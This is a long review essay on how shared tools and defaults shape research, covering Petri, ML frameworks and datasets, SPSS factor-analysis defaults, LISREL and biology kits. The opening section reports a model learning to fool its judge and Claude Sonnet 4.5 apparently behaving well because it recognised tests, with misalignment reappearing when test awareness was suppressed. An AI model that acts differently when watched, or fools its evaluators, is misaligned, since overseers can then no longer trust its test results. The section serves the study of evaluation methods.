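Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, makes it easy to test how a model behaves in simulated multi-turn conversations. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee discovering fraud. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools while the target model responds. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery. Anthropic's *Petri* says that testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work. The Decoder reports that Petri runs on Inspect and that Anthropic first tried it on 14 models.

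Companies and governments quickly began using Petri to check models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version, according to the release announcement, *Petri*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since then, and that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over its development in May 2026.

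Automated auditing works best on common behaviour that appears within a conversation and that a judge can recognise from the text. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge catches 90 percent of real cases but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The judge will flag about 11 conversations, and about one of them will contain deception. If the scenarios provoke deception in 300 of 1,000 conversations, the same judge will flag about 277, and 270 of them will contain deception. Researchers can therefore get much clearer results by studying behaviour that is easy to provoke, even if rare behaviour matters more.

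A judge can also miss behaviour that it doesn't understand or that the target has disguised. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, a model learned to fool its judge during training. Developers don't normally train Petri's target against its judge, so the danger is smaller, but it would grow if they used Petri's scores as a reward. Using models from the same company as auditor, judge and target might add to the problem, because they could share weaknesses.

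Realism is the best-documented difficulty. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The company's interpretability researchers suspected that the model had recognised the tests. They took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this direction while the model ran. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent.

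Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the test conversations more realistic. Version 3.0 introduced an add-on called Dish, which can use a model's real system prompt and scaffold, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. These changes should make the tests more convincing, but they don't replace a check on the model's activations. Outsiders who have access only to a company's public interface can run Petri on its model, but they can't subtract a direction from the model's activations to find out whether it was behaving well because it knew it was being tested.

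## Interviews and citation counts from machine learning

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers on any scale why they chose their methods. However, two teams have interviewed people in neighbouring fields, and others have counted which models, datasets and frameworks machine learning papers use. The interviewees readily say that convenience decides which software they use, but they offer much less evidence that it decides what they study.

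### The software lottery

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each. They covered how the researchers had worked at the start of their careers and how they work now, including which libraries they use and what effect those libraries have had.

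Participants remembered writing code from scratch for each project, or using software from their own research group. One recalled spending about 90 percent of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Then frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch automated the routine mathematics of training neural networks, and more papers came with code that others could run. One participant said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, after Hooker's hardware lottery.

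They also describe shared software as implicit funding. Groups whose projects fit the tools get years of other people's work for free, and many participants said this had let them take on larger projects. Other groups have to compete with them without that help. One participant thought it hopeless to build a system alone and expect it to do well on the major benchmarks. A researcher whose method has no trainer may therefore face more than six weeks of extra programming, because reviewers will compare her new code with competing code that hundreds of people have already tuned.

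These are mostly opinions about the field rather than accounts of particular decisions, and none of the participants quoted describes dropping a specific idea because no tool supported it. Participants also blamed peer reviewers who punish unusual work and the rush of easy papers that follows any breakthrough. The interviewers raised the effects of libraries, so participants may have given libraries more weight than they would have unprompted.

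The sample could also bias the result the other way. Participants needed at least three publications, so someone who gave up on NLP because the tools didn't suit her ideas would probably not have qualified. Only one of the 26 participants worked outside the United States.

### Easier entry and trusted bugs

Participants said shared tools had made the field much easier to enter. New students used to need about six months to get started and now need a few weeks. Most of those who discussed reproducibility thought the tools had improved it, because groups could run one another's code.

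The drawback is that fewer people know what the code does. One participant had stopped asking students to implement methods from scratch because the methods had become too complicated. Another had found many bugs in PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries, but said they are hard to diagnose because people assume the library is right. A third got hugely inflated scores on a well-known dataset from a popular evaluation script that required a particular input format but didn't check for it.

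Such stories make it more plausible that unnoticed settings affect published results, as the experiments on PPO and GRPO suggest. They don't show how often this happens, and some errors have little to do with libraries. One group discovered an hour before a deadline that its students had used two different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The group submitted the paper anyway, reasoning that fixing the mistake could only improve the results.

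### PyTorch and FastDownward

Langenkamp and Yue (2022), in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, used interviews with 23 people to study open-source software across machine learning. In a summary of the project, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describe three effects. Researchers standardise on the same frameworks and kinds of model. They can experiment faster, and sometimes in new ways. Communities also form around the software, and their members report problems, write tutorials and become contributors. These communities are a source of the feedback in Arthur's model.

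Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning, to show how software might favour one branch of AI. A planning program takes a formal description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. PyTorch has a team of full-time engineers, and its users can usually solve a problem with a single web search. FastDownward users have to configure the installation by hand, and the researchers found no answer through web searches for most of the bugs they looked up.

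A difficult installation is a small obstacle by itself, since an extra day would add only about 3 percent to a 32-day project. The lack of answers is worse because it can cause delays throughout the project. But PyTorch may have better support because more people already wanted deep learning, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell admit that they can't separate the merits of deep learning from the help it got from software. They also give an example of people using less convenient tools when they need to. Engineers who verify flight software use theorem provers, which are closely related to planning tools, because deep learning can't guarantee that a program is free of bugs.

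Their interviews are better evidence about the choice of framework. Several interviewees said they picked PyTorch over TensorFlow because it was more intuitive. TensorFlow originally made users define a whole network before running it, while PyTorch ran each operation as the user wrote it. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell believe that ease of use also affects which problems researchers choose, but they infer this from the choice of tool.

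Their best example of software changing ideas is the Tree-LSTM, a network whose shape follows the grammatical structure of each sentence. The newer style of programming made such networks much easier to build. But their claim that these designs were "previously unimaginable" under the define-first approach is too strong, because Richard Socher and colleagues had published tree-shaped networks by 2013.

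Companies strongly influence which work the software makes easy. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found that large firms fund open-source tools partly to recruit their users and partly for indirect control, for example over which chips PyTorch supports. In a thesis with the same title as the paper, Langenkamp (2022) estimates that the average dollar invested in this software creates at least $100 of economic value. If that is roughly right, the implicit funding is very large, and its sponsors can direct it toward their own needs.

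### The same models and the same benchmarks

In NLP, researchers came to share models as well as libraries. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7 percent of the 2021 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 percent in a single year. One introduced the transformer, the network design behind BERT and today's language models, and reached 27 percent in 2021. The other introduced GloVe, a method of representing words as lists of numbers, and reached 21 percent in 2019.

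Citation counts overstate use, and they don't show whether researchers chose a method because it was convenient or because it worked well. Hugging Face made BERT easy to load, but BERT also beat earlier models on many tasks, so people had good reason to use it anyway.

Counts of datasets come closer to measuring use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets and papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

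$$G_s=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_{i}x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. With five datasets and 100 uses, a split of 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 would give that value. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

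The trend was weaker in NLP, the part of the sample closest to language model alignment, and some versions of the analysis showed no increase there. Some concentration is useful, because researchers can't compare methods unless they test them on the same data. More worryingly, new datasets often didn't reduce concentration. For most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, yet in most of these tasks the majority of papers used borrowed ones. Alignment researchers who rely on UltraFeedback might therefore keep using it even if several better preference datasets appeared.

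Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how much the choice of benchmark affects which method appears best. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages results from eight language tasks, and ranked the models again using each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six models came first in at least one set, and the sets produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so their scores were probably close and easy to reorder. But published improvements are also often small, so the same problem affects many of them.

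A benchmark can also favour a whole class of models. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits transformers, which can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. They add that different tasks might have encouraged work on other designs. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. They blame reviewers, who ask for results on the usual benchmarks whether or not those are suitable. An evaluation library makes these results easier to produce, but reviewers would still ask for them without one.

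Convenient data may also have influenced which problems people worked on. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argues that a popular archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine drew too much effort into classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) at the expense of other machine learning problems. The paper cites an earlier essay by Pat Langley in support. Critics of alignment toolkits worry about this kind of blind spot. However, neither interviews nor citation counts can establish which other problems people would have studied without the archive.

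### Taking a framework to different hardware

Switching away from a popular combination of tools can be difficult. In *The Grand Illusion*, which Hooker co-authored, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured one obstacle by testing whether functions from three frameworks would run on both GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips. They tested the most popular functions from each framework and a random selection of the rest, about 65 per framework. The table shows the share that failed at least one test.

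| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were not much more reliable. Among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46 percent failed on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions they timed, 81 percent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. Some of the slowdown may come from the TPU software compiling each function before its first run, which matters much less in a long training run than in a short test.

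Results like these might well lead a PyTorch user to give up on an idea that suits TPUs. But most of the difficulty comes from changing the chip while keeping the framework. A researcher who stays on GPUs can write a new training method in PyTorch with few such failures, and one who wants to use both kinds of chip can learn JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind. Both options take work, but far less than developing a new chip.

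### Frameworks that lost their place

The same interviews and counts are strong evidence against permanent lock-in to a framework. Around 2016, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, researchers were split among Theano, TensorFlow, Torch, MXNet and Caffe2. By June 2022, 62 percent of the public paper implementations listed on the website Papers with Code used PyTorch, 7 percent used TensorFlow and 1 percent used JAX. *Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings on Machine Learning* (2024) notes that Caffe2's developers merged it into PyTorch in 2018. It also lists 177,000 GitHub stars for TensorFlow and 70,000 for PyTorch, even though PyTorch was used in far more of the paper implementations.

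Gururaja and colleagues counted how often NLP papers mentioned each library and found the same rise and fall, including for AllenNLP, a toolkit built for the field. Each new leading library also reached a higher peak than the last. The counts are rough, because searches for the translation toolkit Moses also find authors named Moses, and searches for Hugging Face miss some spellings. Still, they suggest that the field can concentrate increasingly on one library at a time without keeping any of them for long. PyTorch has lasted longer than most. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) still describes it as the dominant framework for language model research, with JAX gaining ground.

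Methods mostly survived these changes because people rewrote the ones they wanted badly enough for whatever framework they were using. Google released BERT in TensorFlow, but *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) points out that Hugging Face's library for such models began as PyTorch-only, and BERT flourished there. RLHF also moved from OpenAI's TensorFlow code to TRL's PyTorch version.

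NLP researchers also abandoned methods that their software had just made easier. PyTorch's flexible style was especially helpful for networks like the Tree-LSTM, whose shape changes with each sentence. Most of the field then moved to transformers, which apply the same layers to every text and would have worked well in the older TensorFlow. Transformers' better results and their suitability for GPUs explain this choice better than PyTorch's convenience does.

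All of these frameworks were built for neural networks, so switching between them can't show whether planning or another branch of AI would have grown with better software. They are also more general than alignment toolkits, since a PyTorch user can write almost any training method. A toolkit's lack of a trainer for a method could therefore discourage a researcher more than an unfamiliar framework would.

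### Evidence about alignment researchers

Citation counts show that RLHF is central to alignment research, but not why. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines the philosophical assumptions in 94 influential papers, starting from four that each had more than 1,000 citations. All four concern learning from human preferences and came from OpenAI or Anthropic, one jointly with DeepMind. The earliest dates from 2017, about three years before TRL. The team chose these papers partly on its own judgement, so they don't measure RLHF's share of the field, but they fit imitation of leading laboratories better than an effect of toolkits.

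TRL let anyone run RLHF, but a commenter on Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary knew of no open-source code for using one language model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Anthropic's Petri now does something similar. Comparing the number of papers on such testing before and after Petri's release could help show whether the lack of code had held researchers back.

Interviewers could learn more about individual decisions by asking alignment researchers to list the last few projects they considered, including those they never started, and the resources they expected each to need. The answers would depend less on general impressions of the field, though people would still forget some ideas and rationalize dropping others. Published papers offer a partial check, because researchers occasionally admit to a practical motive, as Arnesen and colleagues did in choosing DPO for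 debate training. Researchers probably have such motives more often than they admit them, since reviewers prefer a scientific reason.

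## Statistical packages in psychology and the social sciences

Three people at Stanford University wrote SPSS, originally the Statistical Package for the Social Sciences, in 1968, and social scientists have used it for decades. Its history can show what happens when a field keeps the same software for that long. The history of machine learning frameworks can't, because they have tended to be displaced within a few years. Methodologists have long complained about SPSS's defaults, and several have counted how often published studies used those settings. Their counts give a rough idea of how long a questionable setting stays in use and how much of that use is due to the package.

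### Psychologists' statistics as a theory of mind

The boldest claim about tools in psychology concerns statistics, not software. Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argued that the methods psychologists used to test their theories gave them the ideas for new ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Between 1940 and 1955, American experimental psychologists made statistical inference part of their routine. By 1955, more than 80 percent of experimental articles in leading journals used it.
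2. A tool that researchers use every day suggests metaphors for the thing they study.
3. Colleagues who use the same tool find the metaphor easy to understand and accept.
4. Psychologists therefore began to describe the mind itself as a statistician, without new data having pushed them to do so.

According to an older theory of how people detect faint signals, a person notices a dim light or a quiet tone if its effect on the nervous system passes a fixed threshold. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that the brain instead decides between two hypotheses, noise alone and noise plus a signal, after weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had described hypothesis testing in the same way. Experimenters then began to record false alarms and misses separately, which had not been common before.

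Harold Kelley's 1967 theory held that people identify causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a technique that about 70 percent of experimental articles used by then. Earlier researchers had shown people dots that moved as if pushing or chasing one another. Kelley's followers instead gave people information about how often events occurred, because ANOVA needs repeated observations.

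Gigerenzer's best evidence comes from similar ideas that failed. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik described the perceiver as an intuitive statistician who calculated correlations. Correlation was the tool of a rival group of psychologists, and experimenters rejected the analogy. Fritz Heider, whom Kelley credited as an inspiration, had suggested factor analysis as a model of causal reasoning. This was also the rival group's tool, and experimenters ignored the suggestion until Kelley replaced factor analysis with ANOVA. L. L. Thurstone published a model in 1927 that was mathematically equivalent to Tanner and Swets's, but he never took the small step of having the observer weigh the consequences of errors.

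These cases are few, and they have other possible explanations. Brunswik took several years to state the analogy clearly, which must have hurt its reception. Signal detection theory also owes much to radar engineers, so Tanner and Swets could have encountered the idea outside psychology. As Gigerenzer acknowledges, a theory that began as a metaphor can still be right.

Gigerenzer's more practical worry is that researchers import habits along with the tool. Psychology textbooks taught statistics as though every problem had one correct answer, and psychologists then judged ordinary people's reasoning against that answer. In a well-known problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky calculated the probability that it really was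 blue as

$$\frac{0.15\times0.80}{0.15\times0.80+0.85\times0.20}=0.41$$

The median answer was 0.80, which Kahneman and Tversky called an error. Gigerenzer objects that the city's proportions needn't be the right starting point, and that someone who starts from even odds gets exactly 0.80. His objection shows that the correct answer depends on an assumption, but not that the people who answered 0.80 had made that assumption.

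Similarly, alignment researchers who always train models on a single score might start to think of human values as a single score. Counting the methods they use would not reveal this. But software can't have caused the change Gigerenzer describes, because psychologists had adopted statistical inference at least 13 years before SPSS existed. University departments made it a degree requirement, and editors of major journals made significance tests a condition of submission.

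### SPSS in British sociology

Before packages like SPSS, sociologists had to write a Fortran program to analyse a survey by computer. Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne (2008), in *SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, trace how the package changed British sociology over the next 40 years. In the sociology of science, an inscription device is anything that turns raw material into the figures and statements that researchers use as evidence. Uprichard and colleagues argue that SPSS's menus led researchers to make some of these statements routinely and others not at all.

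Uprichard and colleagues' main example is the stem-and-leaf plot, which shows the shape of a set of numbers as a histogram does, but also displays the numbers themselves. SPSS listed histograms in its graph menu, but users had to tick a box elsewhere to get a stem-and-leaf plot. It had no procedure for social network analysis. These are plausible causes of neglect, but Uprichard and colleagues don't count how often sociologists used either technique, in SPSS or in other software.

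Some of SPSS's history suggests that its menus had limited influence on which methods sociologists used. In the early days, sociologists who wanted cluster analysis ran it in another program, CLUSTAN. From 1997, SPSS's owners bought companies that made data mining and text mining software, and promoted "predictive analytics" to businesses. Most British sociologists still kept analysing surveys with the same few procedures, so putting a technique in the package was not enough to interest them in it.

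Uprichard and colleagues also describe a change in teaching, which may have mattered more. In the 1970s, students at the University of Surrey punched their instructions onto cards, sent them to a computer in London and waited until the next day for results or an error message. After SPSS reached personal computers in the mid-1980s, teaching moved into computer labs, where students learned which buttons to click. New textbooks gave less space to how researchers construct and interpret data. The evidence is mostly the recollections of Uprichard and colleagues and their acquaintances, but if they are right, the software changed the textbooks, so the two are not separate influences.

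### Three defaults in factor analysis

Factor analysis offers much better figures. Suppose 500 people answer 20 questions about their mood. Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between their answers with a few unobserved traits, called factors, such as anxiety and sadness. If question $i$ reflects only one factor, the model is

$$x_i=\lambda_iF+u_i$$

where $x_i$ is the standardised answer, $F$ the factor, and $u_i$ everything peculiar to that question, including error. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the question reflects the factor. The user has to choose how to extract the factors, how many to keep, and how to rotate them. Rotation picks the easiest set of loadings to interpret from infinitely many that fit the data equally well.

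SPSS had default settings for how to extract factors, how many to keep and how to rotate them. According to Costello and Osborne's *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2005), its default extraction method was principal components analysis (PCA), and most packages kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. The usual rotation was varimax. Critics call this combination "Little Jiffy".

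PCA has no separate term for $u_i$, so it treats error as something to explain. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common factor analysis versus principal component analysis*, give a formula for the effect in the simplest case, where $m$ questions reflect each factor equally strongly:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{PCA}}=\sqrt{\lambda^2+\frac{1-\lambda^2}{m}}$$

With four questions per factor, a true loading of 0.5 becomes 0.66. With 20 questions, it becomes only 0.54.

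More seriously, the eigenvalue rule can find factors where none exist. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation a component accounts for, and the eigenvalues always average 1. If 20 questions had nothing in common, chance correlations in the sample would still push about half of the eigenvalues above 1, and the rule would keep about ten factors. In 1965, John Horn proposed a better rule, now called parallel analysis, which keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. McArdle (2016) recounts Horn's example with 65 variables and 297 people, in which the eigenvalue rule kept 16 factors and parallel analysis kept nine.

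Varimax forces the factors to be uncorrelated, even though traits such as anxiety and sadness often occur together. Oblique rotation allows factors to correlate, and gives nearly the same result as varimax if they don't.

Users may blame factor analysis itself for the results of these settings. In a 1967 article, J. Scott Armstrong invented an analyst who took 11 measurements of 63 metal boxes. The measurements derived from five basic properties, but Little Jiffy produced three components. Armstrong concluded that factor analysis was a poor way to develop theories. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, put much of the blame on the settings. When they generated boxes by Armstrong's recipe, thickness and width had a correlation of 0.60, but varimax keeps factors uncorrelated. Better settings alone might not have recovered all five properties,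 because the data were also flawed. Factor analysis assumes linear relationships, and volume is not a linear function of length.

Some researchers dispute that PCA is worse. De Winter and Dodou quote the intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen, who often ran both PCA and factor analysis and never found "more than an iota of difference". Costello and Osborne compared the two methods on questionnaires from 24,599 students. PCA seemed to explain about nine percentage points more of the variation, but both methods grouped the questions in the same way. The eigenvalue rule has far fewer defenders. In Costello and Osborne's simulations, it kept too many factors in 36 percent of samples.

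### How long the defaults lasted

The available reviews cover different journals and periods, so they give only a rough picture of the trend.

| Review | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reviews that de Winter and Dodou cite, 1966–2006 | journals in psychology, education and business | 40–67% used PCA |
| Fabrigar and colleagues, 1999 | 217 papers from 1991–95 | 53% of analyses used varimax |
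| Costello and Osborne, 2005 | over 1,700 studies from two years | well over half used PCA with varimax |
| Goretzko and colleagues, 2019 | 304 analyses from 2007–17, excluding PCA | 9% used varimax, 56% the eigenvalue rule and 42% parallel analysis |

SPSS didn't start any of these habits. One of the eight reviews of PCA appeared two years before SPSS, and McArdle traces the whole combination to the psychologist Henry Kaiser in 1960. Kaiser had proposed varimax in 1955, and it was an improvement at the time. A commentary in the journal Psychometrika quotes his complaint that before computers, researchers rotated factors on graphs by subjective judgement, which "was nonsense" scientifically. Like QWERTY, varimax solved an early problem and stayed popular after people had found good alternatives.

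SPSS may still have prolonged the habits. James Steiger, a statistician quoted by de Winter and Dodou, wrote in 2004 that "statistical practice is software-driven". Richard Gorsuch, a factor analyst, suspected that people had invented reasons for preferring PCA because their package used it by default. Teaching then reinforced the default. A handout on Statistics How To (2014) tells students that varimax is the rotation they will use most often and that most published factor analyses use it. When students follow this advice in their own papers, they add to the literature that later handouts cite.

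Warnings had little effect for a long time. In *A Comparison of Factor Analysis Programs in SPSS, BMDP, and SAS*, MacCallum (1983) advised against general use of SPSS for factor analysis and preferred SAS, but SAS also used PCA by default. Twenty years later, Preacher and MacCallum listed recent articles in respected journals that still used Little Jiffy in whole or in part.

The later figures suggest that a missing procedure is a bigger obstacle than a bad default. SPSS users could replace varimax with an oblique rotation by choosing another option in the same menu, but there was no option for parallel analysis. O'Connor (2000), in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components*, reported that neither SPSS nor SAS could run it, and published short programs that added it. The repeated calculations on random data would have been a serious burden in 1965, but by 2000 O'Connor's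 largest test took about six minutes on a personal computer. Even so, Goretzko, Pham and Bühner (2019), in *Exploratory factor analysis*, found the eigenvalue rule in more than half of the analyses they reviewed, while varimax had almost disappeared.

This comparison has weaknesses. Goretzko and colleagues chose two journals that specialise in psychological testing, whose authors probably know more about factor analysis than most. They also excluded PCA, whose users may be more likely to choose varimax. Many authors combined the eigenvalue rule with other rules, and only 10.5 percent of analyses relied on it alone. Parallel analysis also reached 42 percent even though software packages still offer it less widely than other methods, according to a course handout from Portland State University.

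Criticism probably contributed to the change in practice. Among the analyses in papers that cited Fabrigar and colleagues' 1999 critique of factor analysis, every reported rotation was oblique and 88 percent used parallel analysis. But researchers who cite it are likely to be careful anyway, and 82 percent of these analyses still used the eigenvalue rule too.

Free software may have helped too. The R package psych can run parallel analysis, and its default rotation is oblique. Goretzko and colleagues didn't classify papers by software, so their figures can't show whether R users changed first. But PSPP, the GNU project's free replacement for SPSS, still has the old default of keeping factors with eigenvalues of at least 1. Switching packages can also introduce new differences. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, found that SPSS and R implement a common extraction method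 and a common oblique rotation differently under the same names, much as training toolkits do with GRPO.

Whatever the cause, researchers adopted parallel analysis slowly. About half a century after Horn published the method, fewer than half of the analyses in two specialist journals used it.

### Coefficient alpha

Psychologists usually add up the answers to several questions to get one score, and report coefficient alpha as a measure of the score's reliability. For $k$ questions with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and a total score with variance $\sigma_X^2$,

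$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Many researchers wrongly read a high alpha as a sign that the questions measure one thing. Alpha is 0.72 for six standardised questions that all have correlations of 0.3 with one another. It is also 0.72 if the six questions form two sets of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each set and zero between them, even though the total then mixes two unrelated traits.

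Alpha also tends to underestimate reliability when some questions reflect the trait more strongly than others. Omega, which Roderick McDonald developed in the 1970s, allows for this by using the loadings from a factor analysis:

$$\omega=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2+\sum_i(1-\lambda_i^2)}$$

For four questions with loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, omega is 0.71 and alpha is 0.68. The difference is small even though two of the loadings are twice the others, so a researcher gains little by switching from alpha to omega unless the questions are very uneven.

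SPSS calculates alpha by default in its reliability procedure and added omega only in the early 2020s, long after free R packages had it. But omega's absence can't fully explain why researchers favor alpha, because few of them report $\lambda_2$, which SPSS has long offered in the same dialog box as alpha. Louis Guttman published the formulas for both in 1945, six years before Lee Cronbach named alpha. Both are lower limits on reliability, and $\lambda_2$ is always at least as good as alpha.

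Textbooks and reviewers explain better than the software does why researchers kept reporting Cronbach's alpha when a better measure, $\lambda_2$, was one click away in SPSS. Cronbach's paper was famous well before SPSS existed, and researchers learned from Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* to treat 0.70 as an acceptable value. Authors can compare their alpha with that number and with earlier studies of the same questionnaire, but they would have to explain what $\lambda_2$ is. The habit continued even after Cronbach wrote, in a paper published in 2004, that alpha was no longer the best way to examine most data.

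### How LISREL widened the choice of methods

LISREL, which the Swedish statisticians Karl Jöreskog and Dag Sörbom developed in the 1970s, had the opposite effect to a restrictive default. It made structural equation modelling practicable for ordinary researchers. This method combines factor analysis with a set of regressions between the factors:

$$\eta=B\eta+\Gamma\xi+\zeta$$

Here $\xi$ contains the factors taken as given, $\eta$ the factors to be explained, and $\zeta$ the part of $\eta$ left unexplained. $\Gamma$ and $B$ contain the strengths of the effects. For example, a researcher could propose that support from teachers raises pupils' motivation, which raises their grades. The researcher could then measure each factor with several questions or tests and estimate all the effects together.

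The main benefit of a structural equation model is that it separates the traits from errors in measuring them. Suppose support and motivation have a true correlation of 0.6, and the questionnaire for each has a reliability of 0.7. The correlation between the total scores will be only about $0.6\times\sqrt{0.7\times0.7}=0.42$. The model can recover the 0.6 if its assumptions hold.

Researchers had wanted to do this kind of work before LISREL. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causal paths around 1920, and Otis Dudley Duncan introduced them to his fellow sociologists in 1966. The obstacle was computation. D. N. Lawley published the maximum likelihood method for factor analysis in 1940, but it was of little practical use until Jöreskog found a reliable algorithm in 1967. Computers alone would not have been enough, and neither would textbooks, because students could not have done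 these calculations by hand.

The new methods also improved older ones. Preacher and MacCallum recommend choosing the number of factors with fit measures developed for structural equation models, which is another way to avoid the eigenvalue rule.

LISREL also had a narrowing influence. Many researchers called structural equation modelling as a whole "LISREL", and early users had to describe their theories in the program's matrices of linear effects. Uprichard and colleagues complain that linear models dominated quantitative sociology in Britain, at the expense of methods that compare whole cases and allow different combinations of causes to produce the same outcome. They attribute this partly to programmes led by Nuffield College, Oxford. Linear regression was also standard long before LISREL. Rival programs such as EQS, AMOS and Mplus, and later the free R package lavaan, ended LISREL's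 dominance, but structural equation modelling remained dominant. Researchers could change programs easily because the equations were public and a model written for one program could usually be rewritten for another.

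## Software and instruments in biology, brain imaging, chemistry and economics

Researchers in other sciences have also relied on shared tools for decades, and not all of those tools are software. A set of ready-made enzymes or a specially bred fly can make one kind of experiment much easier than another, just as SPSS made some statistical tests easier than others. Five cases from cancer research, genetics, brain imaging, chemistry and economics each show a different effect of shared tools. They also give some idea of how long a field takes to notice and correct a tool's faults. Alignment toolkits are still too new to provide that evidence.

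### Cancer genes and cloning kits

Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) draws on interviews and laboratory visits to explain how a theory and the techniques for testing it spread together through American cancer research as a "standardized package". The theory was that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The techniques were recombinant DNA methods, which let biologists cut out a gene, copy it in bacteria and read its sequence.

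Until the mid-1970s, nobody had the techniques to test a theory of cancer at the level of genes. By 1977 it was possible to clone and sequence the genes of complex organisms, but only specialists could do it. Over the next few years the work became routine. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, a 1982 manual set out the procedures as recipes, and a nonprofit collection supplied DNA probes (pieces of DNA that find a matching gene) for little more than the cost of shipping. One laboratory got so many requests for its two oncogene probes that a technician spent all day making and mailing them. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything, and seven months later the student had worked out the order of about 1,000 bases.

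Fujimura argues that the package spread because it offered "doable" problems. A new assistant professor needed data quickly to win a first grant, and an oncogene project came with clear steps, materials that anyone could order and a good chance of publication. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, because the agency created the category only in 1983. By contrast, the National Cancer Institute's spending on chemotherapy research had fallen by about 30 percent in six years, although the institute's director said some of that work was no longer needed.

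Researchers had reasons to move besides convenience. Those who studied tumour viruses had an incentive because the institute had broken up its virus programme in 1980 after years of criticism. By 1984, according to Fujimura, people were joining mainly because so many others had. Fujimura had no comparison group, such as an equally promising theory without ready-made probes, so we can't tell from the study how much difference the kits made.

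The concentration was not clearly a mistake, either. The theory held up well, and J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989 for discovering where the viral versions of these genes came from. Slower work probably suffered, though. One senior investigator told Fujimura that newcomers avoided the hard, fundamental problems and added small pieces to a "well-plowed field".

### The standard fruit fly

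Thomas Hunt Morgan started working with the fruit fly *Drosophila* in 1908 because it was cheap to keep, according to Macmillan's *Fruit Fly, Drosophila melanogaster*. Two years later he found a white-eyed male among the normal red-eyed flies, and breeding experiments with it showed that genes are on chromosomes.

Morgan's students then used flies to map genes. Paired chromosomes swap pieces when a fly makes eggs, and the swap is more likely to separate two genes if they are far apart. The distance between two genes, in map units, is roughly

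$$100\times\frac{\text{offspring with a new combination of the two traits}}{\text{all offspring}}$$

If 80 of 1,000 offspring have a new combination of traits A and B, the genes are 8 units apart. If C is 5 units from B and 13 from A, the order on the chromosome must be A, B, C.

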